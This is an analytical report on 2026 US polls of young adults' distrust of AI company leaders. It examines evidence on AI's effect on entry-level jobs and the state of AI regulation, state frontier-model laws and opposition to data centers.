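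In the Axios poll's most positive result, 71% said they were as comfortable with AI as a year earlier, or more so. This is compatible with Pew's finding that concern is rising, because the 71% includes people who disliked AI just as much in 2026 as in 2025. The other 29% had presumably mostly become less comfortable. Pew's figure for concern among people under 30 rose by 8 points over the past year, and far fewer than 29% would need to change their minds to produce that rise.

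People can also use a product without trusting those who run it. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a chapter needs a good enough explanation, and can often check it against the book. But the student never sees the decisions that determine whether Altman acts responsibly, such as what OpenAI does with people's data, when it releases a new model and which customers it accepts. Similarly, someone may take the bus to work every day and still suspect the bus company's managers of skimping on repairs.

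Young adults also trust AI with some tasks and not others. In the fall of 2025, Harvard IOP found that 52% trusted it to help with assignments at work or school, but only 25% trusted it for medical advice and 18% for mental health support. A few months later, Pew found similar rates of actual use among people under 30, with 27% using chatbots for medical advice and 20% for emotional support. Because the two polls questioned different people, we can't tell whether those who use AI for these tasks are the ones who trust it. But the totals are what we would expect if people mostly used AI for tasks they think it can do.

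Some AI use is not fully voluntary. In the Gallup study for Walton, 52% of school students thought they would need to know how to use AI in higher education, and 48% expected to use it in their careers. A student who gives up AI on principle may fall behind classmates who keep using it, while the company that makes it loses only one user among hundreds of millions. Even a student who strongly distrusts the company therefore has little reason to stop.

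Regular use does not necessarily make people more favorable to AI. In the Gallup study, the share of young people who thought AI would help them find accurate information fell from 43% to 37% in a year, and the share who thought it would help them come up with ideas fell from 42% to 31%. Among people under 30 in Pew's February survey, 25% thought chatbots helped their creativity and 20% thought they hurt it. Gallup's report, quoted in Walsh (2026), describes a generation, including its daily users, as "neither wholly rejecting AI nor fully embracing it".

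Among adults in general, though, people who use AI more also view it more favorably. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that daily users' answers differed from those of the whole country by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. Using AI may make people more positive about it, or people who are already positive may use it more.

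Young adults use AI more than the oldest adults do, yet more of them expect it to harm the country. Differences in use alone would produce the opposite pattern. If each group had been as negative as all adults with the same level of use, about 38% of young adults and 42% of people aged 65 and over would have expected harm. The actual figures were 47% and 30%.

The CNBC poll's respondents come from a panel that Generation Lab recruits through online ads, and the panel may contain too many keen AI users. The firm's August figures for Gemini (48%) and Claude (20%) are well above the 30% and 10% of people under 30 who told Pew in February that they ever used them. Half a year of growth could account for some of the difference, and the figures for ChatGPT are identical, at 61%. But if the panel does have too many keen users, and they are milder toward the industry than other young adults, the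 poll will have slightly overstated trust in the nine leaders.

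## Is AI harming young people's careers?

TechSpot reports that 45% of young adults in the CNBC poll expected AI to have a negative effect on their careers and 10% expected a positive one. No press report describes how the other 45% answered, but they may have expected no effect or not known what to expect.

Labor market research partly supports the pessimists. Since late 2022, employment among the youngest workers has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because companies are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI, and the harm measured so far is much smaller than what the pessimists fear.

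### The same fear in different words

In a Harvard Youth Poll of people aged 18 to 29, conducted in November 2025, 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration (Estrada, 2025, *Gen Z fears AI will upend careers. Can leaders change the narrative?*). But only about 45% of the same people said that AI would reduce opportunities, while 14% expected gains, 17% expected no change and 23% were unsure. So at least about one in seven called AI a threat without predicting that it would reduce opportunities, which is consistent because a threat may never come true.

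The question about opportunities is the closer match to CNBC's, and the results are similar. If the missing 45% in the CNBC poll split the way Harvard's respondents did, about 19% of young adults expected no effect on their careers and 26% weren't sure, but that is only a guess.

People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general than on their own. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to take away jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026). Even among people aged 65 and over, most of whom are retired, 63% expected the same. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that workers expected AI to eliminate jobs but didn't think their own would disappear.

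CNBC ran another survey on the subject in May 2026 with the polling company SurveyMonkey. SurveyMonkey (2026) reports that 65% of students thought AI was taking away opportunities for entry-level workers. Among workers of all ages, 19% said AI made their own job feel less secure. Of these workers of all ages, 42% named the economy as the biggest threat to their job security, 17% named AI, and 16% named poor management.

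| Statement | Poll | Respondents | Agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will take away jobs over the next two decades | Pew, June 2026 | Ages 18 to 29 | 73 |
| AI is taking away entry-level opportunities | SurveyMonkey, May 2026 | Students | 65 |
| AI is a threat to my job prospects | Harvard, November 2025 | Ages 18 to 29 | 59 |
| AI has made me more pessimistic about the job market | SurveyMonkey, May 2026 | Students | 56 |
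| AI will have a negative effect on my career | CNBC, August 2026 | Ages 18 to 34 | 45 |
| AI makes my job feel less secure | SurveyMonkey, May 2026 | Workers of all ages | 19 |
| I lost a job because my employer replaced me with AI | Axios, July–August 2026 | Ages 18 to 34 | 3 |

The last row comes from Generation Lab's poll for Axios. Talev reports that another 24% knew someone who had lost a job to AI, while 61% knew nobody. The 27% in her opening sentence is the sum of the 3% and the 24%, and is easy to misread as the share of young adults who have lost a job to AI.

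The 3% is about 32 people and may be mostly noise. Mercer's test of opt-in polls showed that a paid online survey can easily produce a few percent of false claims. Honest respondents can also be wrong, because laid-off workers often know only the reason their employer gave them. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn't irrational* that nearly 60% of hiring managers reportedly use AI as an excuse for layoffs and hiring freezes because it sounds better than the real reasons.

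The question also misses anyone whom AI has kept out of work, because a graduate can't report losing a job that a company never advertised. In the same poll, 78% said that finding a job would be somewhat or very difficult if they were looking today, although they may have blamed the economy rather than AI.

### How researchers look for AI's effect

To estimate AI's effect on jobs, economists compare groups of workers whom they expect AI to affect differently. Job counts from before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 are weak evidence on their own, because interest rates, consumer demand and much else changed over the same years.

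Researchers rate each occupation's exposure, meaning how many of its tasks a language model could do. Software development and customer service rank high, and cleaning and manual labor rank low. Then they compare how employment in high- and low-exposure occupations has changed since late 2022. A recession that hit both groups equally would not affect this comparison.

Office work and manual work differ in many ways besides AI, so researchers also compare workers by age. A slump in office work alone should hurt experienced office workers too, so if only the youngest fall behind, the cause must be something that affects beginners in particular. AI is a plausible cause because beginners tend to do standardized tasks that they learned from textbooks. But remote work could also hurt beginners most, so the age comparison narrows the possible causes without identifying one.

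The best-known study of this kind is Stanford University's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP. It followed the same firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. For every 100 young workers each set of occupations had at the start, the more exposed set had 89 by June 2026 and the less exposed set had 110. The study's headline figure, 19%, is how far 89 is below 110. The same gap was 15% in July 2025.

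Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10%, as fast as employment of young workers in the less exposed ones.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs, and base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps with them. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but not in the second. The AI explanation fairly specifically predicts both this pattern and the age pattern, and interest rates wouldn't obviously produce either.

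Most of the CNBC poll's respondents were probably outside the group with the clearest losses. The gap is large at ages 22 to 25, but the estimates for workers aged 26 to 34 are much smaller and mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Even at 22 to 25, total employment in the ADP firms fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in more exposed ones.

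The same numbers also give a rough upper limit on the harm. More exposed occupations employed about 57% of this age group in November 2022. If AI caused the entire gap, and those occupations would otherwise have grown by 10% like the rest, the age group would have about 12% more jobs without AI. The true effect is probably much smaller, since some young people who missed out on exposed jobs took others instead.

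### Rival explanations

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and Lichtenberg reports that some economists see the weak entry-level market as partly an overcorrection for excessive hiring in 2021. Remote work is a third possible cause, because it makes beginners harder to train.

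Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether over-hiring explained the result by leaving out computer occupations, which barely changed it, and then technology firms, which reduced it slightly. To test the other explanations, they compared occupations that were similarly sensitive to interest rates, similarly suited to remote work, or similar in their share of college graduates. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

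| Characteristics held equal | Shortfall (percentage points) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 8 |
| Suitability for remote work | 15 | 9 |
| Share of college graduates | 9 | 10 |
| All three | 8 | 11 |

Accounting for interest rates doesn't change the estimate, and remote work changes it little. Accounting for education halves it, and the margin of error then includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Perhaps something other than AI has hurt educated young people, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. Or perhaps AI affects them because of their education, since language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, comparing only occupations with similar education removes part of AI's effect. The two explanations are hard to separate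 with payroll data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

Another difficulty is that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier boom, which was over by November 2022, but the other 17 took young workers below their 2018 and 2019 level. A return to normal should have stopped at that level, so the further fall is a good argument that something new has happened since, but not that AI is the cause.

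ADP's payroll data also covers only its clients, not the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in that data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey's gap could easily be zero. The two sources agree well on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree most on education, health and public administration. Young office workers therefore have better evidence for their worries than young people in general.

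In their summary of the latest revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates comparing workers within the same firm have become more sensitive to technical choices. They call their results descriptive and say no single study can settle the question.

### What other studies find

Other studies using different data have found similar patterns. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed study from November, found that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations weren't losing their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. The Dallas Fed reported in January that employment had fallen more in occupations with greater AI exposure, but only among younger workers.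 It traced this mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labor force, as students do when they graduate, rather than to unemployed people taking longer to find jobs. Both studies suggest that the problem is in hiring, though they differ on who is having trouble finding work.

*Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, sorted people by college major and measured each major's exposure to AI by the occupations its graduates used to enter. A computer science graduate who can't find programming work and takes a job in a shop would count as a shop worker in the payroll study, which sorted people by their current job, but still counts as a computer science graduate here. New graduates in the most exposed majors had employment rates 5 percentage points lower at first, and earned 13% less, partly because more of them went into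 lower-paying industries.

The main evidence against harm comes from *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), by two economists at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group is always higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so they compared it with the four previous summers and found no spike. It also had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree.

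The official unemployment rate counts only people who have recently looked for a job, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted one but weren't searching. That raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but they again found no significant increase in 2026.

This is fairly strong evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment in 2026. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline, since three of the four comparison summers came after ChatGPT's release. If AI had been reducing hiring a little more each year, the earlier summers would already reflect part of the effect. The unemployment rate also doesn't count graduates who settle for a worse job, and the survey includes so few people in this age group that it could miss a modest effect.

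The Budget Lab at Yale University measured how the mix of occupations across the whole labor market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Large-scale automation by AI should have reduced the share of workers in the jobs at greatest risk, but the Lab found broad stability, one of its researchers writes in an article for Brookings. That period ended in the summer of 2025, but the ADP payroll data show much the same a year later. Employment in the ADP firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. These overall figures could hide trouble for beginners, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

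### The job market for recent graduates

Recent graduates were struggling in early 2026, whatever the cause. In the first quarter, 5.7% were unemployed and 41.5% of those with jobs were underemployed, meaning their work didn't require a bachelor's degree, according to New York Fed figures in Quartz (2026). Entrepreneur's *How Today's Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years* gives their unemployment rate as 5.6%, compared with 4.2% for the whole workforce, although graduates normally do better than average. The New York Fed had put underemployment even higher, at 42.5%, at the end of 2025. Lichtenberg notes that this was the highest figure since 2020, so graduates had faced similar underemployment before ChatGPT existed.

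The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years for young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees work in occupations much less exposed to AI. The institute concludes that AI probably isn't driving the weakness in the job market. The Richmond Fed (2026) similarly calculated that workers in less exposed occupations account for about half of the overall decline in the rate at which unemployed people find jobs.

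This rules out AI as the only cause, but AI could still be making a general slowdown worse for some people. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), another Richmond Fed study, found that job finding had slowed more in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others. Higher Ed Dive reports that two economists call the present economy "low-hire, low-fire" because companies are keeping their staff but recruiting few people. The economists attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. On their account, AI raises the entry requirements for a first job rather than doing the job itself.

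The New York Fed's researchers estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic, The Daily Upside reports. The rise is small, from an average of 3.1% among graduates under 29 in the three years before the pandemic to 3.7% between 2022 and 2025. Remote work would therefore account for about 0.4 of the 0.6 percentage points, leaving 0.2 for everything else, including AI. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026, but remote work made little difference in the payroll study. The studies measure different things, since someone who gives up on programming and finds other work lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment.

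An average over 2022 to 2025 is also weak evidence about 2026. AI's share of the problem may have grown since then, as the widening gap in the payroll data suggests.

### Students are changing their plans

Fewer undergraduates enrolled in computer science in the fall of 2026, and students had already said that AI was changing their choices. In SurveyMonkey's May survey, 10% had changed their field of study because of AI and another 29% were considering it. Lichtenberg reports that 16% of college students had changed their major. Economists at Goldman Sachs, quoted in Fortune (2026), expected a faster shift than usual. Students normally take a few years to react to a bad job market, because they first have to see how older classmates fare and can't easily switch majors late. But AI's effect on jobs is constantly in the news.

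However, computer science may be a special case. Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* did not find students avoiding exposed degrees in general. One possible reason, according to the group, is that nobody knows which degrees AI will make more valuable, so students have little basis for choosing. Someone who switches from computer science to accounting may still end up in an exposed field.

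Falling enrollment suggests that some students take the danger seriously enough to give up a degree that recently led to well-paid work, but it doesn't show that they are right. If enough students leave, those who stay may even find jobs more easily, because fewer graduates will be competing in four years.

### Harm now and harm later

CNBC asked how AI *will* affect people's careers. A 22-year-old has more than 40 years of work ahead, and none of the studies covers more than the first four years after ChatGPT's release. Weak effects so far therefore can't show that the 45% are wrong.

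This matters more than usual because AI has improved so quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI could solve 4.4% of one set of software engineering problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Models have become far more capable since. Most of the job market data come from years when companies had weaker systems and were only starting to use them. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces use AI for its effect on graduates to be detectable. Firms also need time to reorganize after they adopt a new tool, so employment in 2026 partly reflects what AI could do in 2024 or 2025.

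Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to predict whether the gap will keep growing, and they point out that earlier waves of technology ended with continued employment and higher real wages. But such an adjustment can take years, and some young adults could end up worse off even if the next generation gains.

A weak start can also do lasting damage to a career. People who spend their first years in jobs that don't use their degree miss the experience that later employers ask for, and if firms train fewer beginners now, they'll have fewer experienced workers to hire later. It looks reasonable for a 24-year-old in customer service or programming to expect some career harm from AI. There is little evidence of harm so far for a 33-year-old nurse, whose expectation of it would rest almost entirely on what AI may be able to do later.

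### Does career fear explain the distrust?

Career fear, TechRadar's explanation for the distrust, can't be the whole story, and the published totals are enough to show it.

Many respondents who did not expect AI to harm their careers still distrusted AI leaders. Even if all of the 45% who expected harm distrusted Satya Nadella, the other 20 points of his 65% distrust share must have come from the 55% who did not, which means at least 36% of that group distrusted him. For Alex Karp, the same calculation gives at least 65%. Most of that group must also have chosen "don't trust" for Peter Thiel and Dario Amodei, and probably for Sundar Pichai.

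Fear about their careers could still add to young people's distrust. For example, if 80% of those who expected harm distrusted Nadella, compared with 53% of everyone else, the total would match the published 65%. About 490 respondents expected harm and 598 didn't, so CNBC could detect any difference larger than about 8 points, even with a design effect of 1.8. But such a difference would not prove that one attitude caused the other, because someone who dislikes AI for another reason might well expect it to damage their career and also distrust the people who sell it.

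Students could also distrust the heads of AI companies for reasons unrelated to their own jobs. In SurveyMonkey's survey, 36% had at some point avoided AI because of its effect on the environment, 36% for moral or ethical reasons and 37% over privacy.

The leaders have also taken very different positions on jobs, as Fairlie and Wu describe. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Jensen Huang called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", and Sam Altman said he had expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Yet Amodei's trust share was 24% and Huang's was between 26% and 29%, a gap of at most about 5 points. The gap should have been clearly larger if young adults judged the leaders mainly on jobs and knew what each had said.

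## What rules do young adults want, and how have lawmakers and companies responded?

Most young adults in the CNBC poll wanted someone other than AI companies to make the rules for AI. TechRadar reports that 40% chose the federal government, 36% chose an independent expert body, and 8% said AI "shouldn't be regulated". Sixty percent wanted data center construction to slow down, and 15% wanted it to speed up.

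By early December 2026, the federal government had done little of what young adults wanted. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and no independent body had the power to write rules for AI companies. But three states had passed laws covering the largest developers, and local opposition had held up many data centers.

### Who should make the rules?

The question was apparently about who should set the rules, so everyone who picked the government or the experts wanted rules of some kind. They made up at least 76% of respondents, compared with 8% who wanted none. The 40% alone is easy to misread as the share of young adults who want regulation. Wilkins reports it without the 36%, and Lahiri reports the 36% without the 40%.

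It is unclear how the other 16% answered. 凤凰网's *美媒最新调查* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's coverage, says that three-quarters of respondents wanted the government or independent experts to be in charge, rather than the AI companies themselves. "AI companies" may therefore have been another answer. The 16% could also include people who preferred state governments, weren't sure or skipped the question.

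That summary has problems of its own. It quotes a CNBC presenter as saying that 65% trusted no leader in the field, but 65% is the share who distrusted Satya Nadella. The two figures could match only if everyone who trusted anyone on the list also trusted him. It also says 30% expected AI to help their careers at least somewhat, whereas TechRadar gives 10%. (Both could be right if the 10% counts only the most positive answer.)

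Trusting an AI leader and wanting outsiders to make the rules are compatible views, and some respondents held both. Since 35% of respondents trusted Nadella and at most 24% chose neither the government nor the experts, at least 11% must have trusted him and chosen one of the two.

The government's 4-point lead over an expert body may not be real. If each respondent gave one answer, the margin of error for that gap is 5.2 points, even before accounting for any design effect. The two answers also overlap, because Congress could pass a law that creates an expert body, and a respondent who wanted that had to guess which answer to pick.

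### What other polls found

The two Annenberg surveys from 2026 also asked about AI rules. All the figures in this table come from Annenberg.

| Answer | Asked in | Ages 18 to 29 (%) | All adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July | 74 | 68 |
| Government has done too much | June–July | 9 | 8 |
| Federal government should take the lead | February–March | 50 | 52 |
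| State governments should take the lead | February–March | 15 | 15 |
| Not sure who should take the lead | February–March | 36 | 33 |
| Oppose new data centers in my area | June–July | 70 | 61 |
| Support new data centers in my area | June–July | 8 | 14 |

In the Annenberg survey, 9% of young adults thought the government had done too much, close to the 8% in the CNBC poll who wanted no regulation. Unlike Annenberg, though, Generation Lab doesn't use a probability sample. Only about 215 people in each Annenberg round were under 30, so the figures for that age group have a margin of error of about 8 points.

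Like young adults, most people aged 65 and over want more regulation, with 70% saying the government had done too little. Answers differed more by party than by age, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little.

When Annenberg offered young adults only the federal government and the states as possible leaders, more than a third weren't sure. Some might have picked an expert body if it had been an option. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, more than twice the 36% in the CNBC poll, probably because people could support independent standards without rejecting the government as a rule-maker.

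Polls of older groups also show a broad demand for action. In a May Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

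Quinnipiac also found that 74% of Americans didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Newsweek describes the question as being about the leaders as a group, so people didn't need to know any names. The figure falls within the CNBC poll's range, so, like Gallup's result on businesses, it suggests that unfamiliar names don't explain all of the distrust.

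The 40% in the CNBC poll who chose the government to make AI rules must have included many who had little faith in it. In the spring Harvard poll, only 15% of young adults trusted the federal government most or all of the time. Axios reports that in a YouGov poll for the Little Tech Association, nearly half of adults trusted no institution to manage AI, including Congress, the Trump administration and state officials. Young adults with little faith in the government may still have chosen it because only a government can force companies to follow rules.

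### Federal rules and the fight over state laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject. Since 2025, much of the argument in Washington has been about whether to preempt state AI laws, and much less about what should replace them.

In June 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Supporters then hoped to put it in the annual defense bill. In a letter published by Representative Matsui's office (2025), lawmakers opposed that plan and accused the White House of trying to coerce states by threatening their federal funding. StateScoop (2025) reported that the defense bill omitted the moratorium and that President Trump promised to create "one rulebook" by executive order instead.

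The order told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, thinks Congress should settle the matter because challengers can sue over only one state law at a time and must prove that it is unconstitutional (WLF, 2026).

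In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) says the White House framework would shield developers from lawsuits and create no new federal agency to write rules, and that the technology industry praised it. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

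None of this produced a law before the midterm elections in November. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before then was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

The CNBC poll can't show which side young adults would take, because someone who wants federal rules might want them to replace state laws or to add to them. Annenberg's question has the same problem, since the federal government can "take the lead" and still leave room for the states. But people who chose the government because they distrust AI executives would probably dislike a framework that protects those executives' companies from lawsuits.

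Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control on January 3, 2027, when they will also gain the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Senate Democrats were soon debating how to set up AI guardrails quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

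Several proposals are now competing:

- Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post of majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the harm their products cause (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).
- Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI. In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he also asks the Senate to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems on their own.
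- Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities.
- In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are starting a caucus on AI safety. One of them, George Whitesides, said in a statement quoted by Newsweek that choosing between doing nothing and banning AI is "a false choice".

Passing any of this will be hard. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Trump can also veto a bill, and he has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, doubts that Congress will act. He says technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who vote on those laws, and that Congress won't "bite the hand that feeds it".

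### What the states have done

Three states have gone further than Congress with laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes all three.

| Law | In effect from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
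| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The New York law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger reason to comply.

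These laws mainly require companies to explain what they are doing. A safety framework is a company's own plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models, so the company decides much of what goes into it. A respondent who wanted the government to "set rules" may have meant something stricter, such as limits on what a company can release.

The three laws also leave out much of what young adults worry about. Their main requirements deal with serious safety failures and have little to do with entry-level jobs, schoolwork or electricity bills. The laws regulate the developers of frontier models, not how an immigration agency uses data software, so they probably wouldn't affect the disputed contracts of Palantir, whose chief executive, Karp, was the least trusted of the nine leaders.

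### An independent expert body

No existing institution matches the answer that 36% chose. The closest match is the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

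Auditors check whether a company follows the rules, but they don't write them. If the rules are weak, a company with weak safety measures can pass even a strict audit. Audits could still address one cause of distrust, which is that outsiders have no way to check what a company claims about its models.

The federal proposals have the same limit. Van Hollen and Hickenlooper both want outside evaluation of AI companies, but the new committees that they and Senator Elissa Slotkin propose would consist of politicians. Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress formed in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. The White House framework, by contrast, would avoid creating a new rulemaking agency.

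It would also be hard to keep an expert body independent. People with deep knowledge of frontier models often work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. If the body hired them, the public might distrust it as they do the executives, but without them it might not know enough to write good rules.

### Data centers

Opponents have had more success against data centers. A town can refuse a building permit, but it can't stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $156 billion in all of 2025, The News International reports, citing Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes. That is more than three times the quarterly average for 2025, although many delayed projects may still open.

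Annenberg's results suggest that this opposition has grown quickly. Between its two rounds, about four months apart, the share of adults who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Among people under 30 it rose from 58% to 70%, and among those aged 65 and over from 41% to 57%. Opposition also rose by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people questioned in both rounds, so people did change their minds.

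CNBC asked about data center construction in general, while Annenberg asked about the respondent's own area, so someone could want more data centers but not nearby. Support was low in both surveys, with 15% of young adults in the CNBC poll wanting faster construction and 8% in the Annenberg survey supporting a data center nearby.

Efforts to turn this opposition into law have had mixed results. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large new data centers, but the governor vetoed it. The governors of New York, a Democrat, and Texas, a Republican, have recently moved to slow construction, according to the Chinese summary of the CNBC poll. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Another House Democrat, Greg Landsman, wants to combine proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy in one bill, Broadband Breakfast reports.

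Companies are still building data centers, and TechSpot puts Google's spending on expanding its computing capacity at up to $205 billion. The industry's main concession so far has been pledging to cover its data centers' electricity costs.

Campaigners against data centers cite water use, rising utility bills and the loss of farmland. People might raise the same objections to a data center run by a company they admired, so opposition to data centers is not a reliable measure of distrust in AI leaders. Some opponents probably do connect the two, because a data center is the one part of the AI industry that they can see and vote on.

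### How the leaders have answered

None of the coverage quotes any of the nine leaders responding to the CNBC poll. Several have talked about public hostility to AI, though, and their explanations for it are quite different.

In January 2026, Jensen Huang said on a podcast that the backlash had been "extremely hurtful" and blamed "doomers" for spreading a negative "narrative" (Dupré, in *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*). Warnings of disaster may well have made people more afraid. Quinnipiac found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But as Dupré points out, many of the gravest warnings come from AI executives. Huang's explanation also can't account for worries about electricity bills or a first job, which don't depend on a fear of human extinction.

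In February, Sam Altman said that "looking at what's possible", the public's embrace of AI "does feel sort of surprisingly slow". His comment was more about adoption than trust, and faster adoption wouldn't necessarily bring more trust, since many young adults already use ChatGPT without trusting him.

In a 6,500-word manifesto published in August, Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" and disagreed with AI developers who think the technology will eliminate most jobs. According to Common Dreams, Russell Brandom of TechCrunch argued that the message would fail because it came from Zuckerberg. Brandom attributed much of people's distrust of technology executives on AI to their experience of social media. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a lawsuit over social media's effects on young users and to set a default two-hour daily limit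 for teenagers.

Amodei came closest to accepting the public's view. In his August post he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said he didn't think any publicity campaign could solve it. He thought "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that could. Medicine is a sensible place to start, since it was the only one of 13 areas in Annenberg's surveys where more adults expected AI to do good than harm. But a cure would mainly show that AI is useful, whereas CNBC asked whether leaders act responsibly. A company could help cure a disease and still handle its other products badly.

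By the fall, several leaders also supported slowing AI development so that regulation could catch up, Ortutay and Sanders report. Amodei said he would be open to a pause that outsiders could verify, if it was "truly global" and included China. He thought that was unlikely, so he proposed that democracies slow down under "strong regulation" while limiting China's access to advanced chips. Trump opposed a slowdown.

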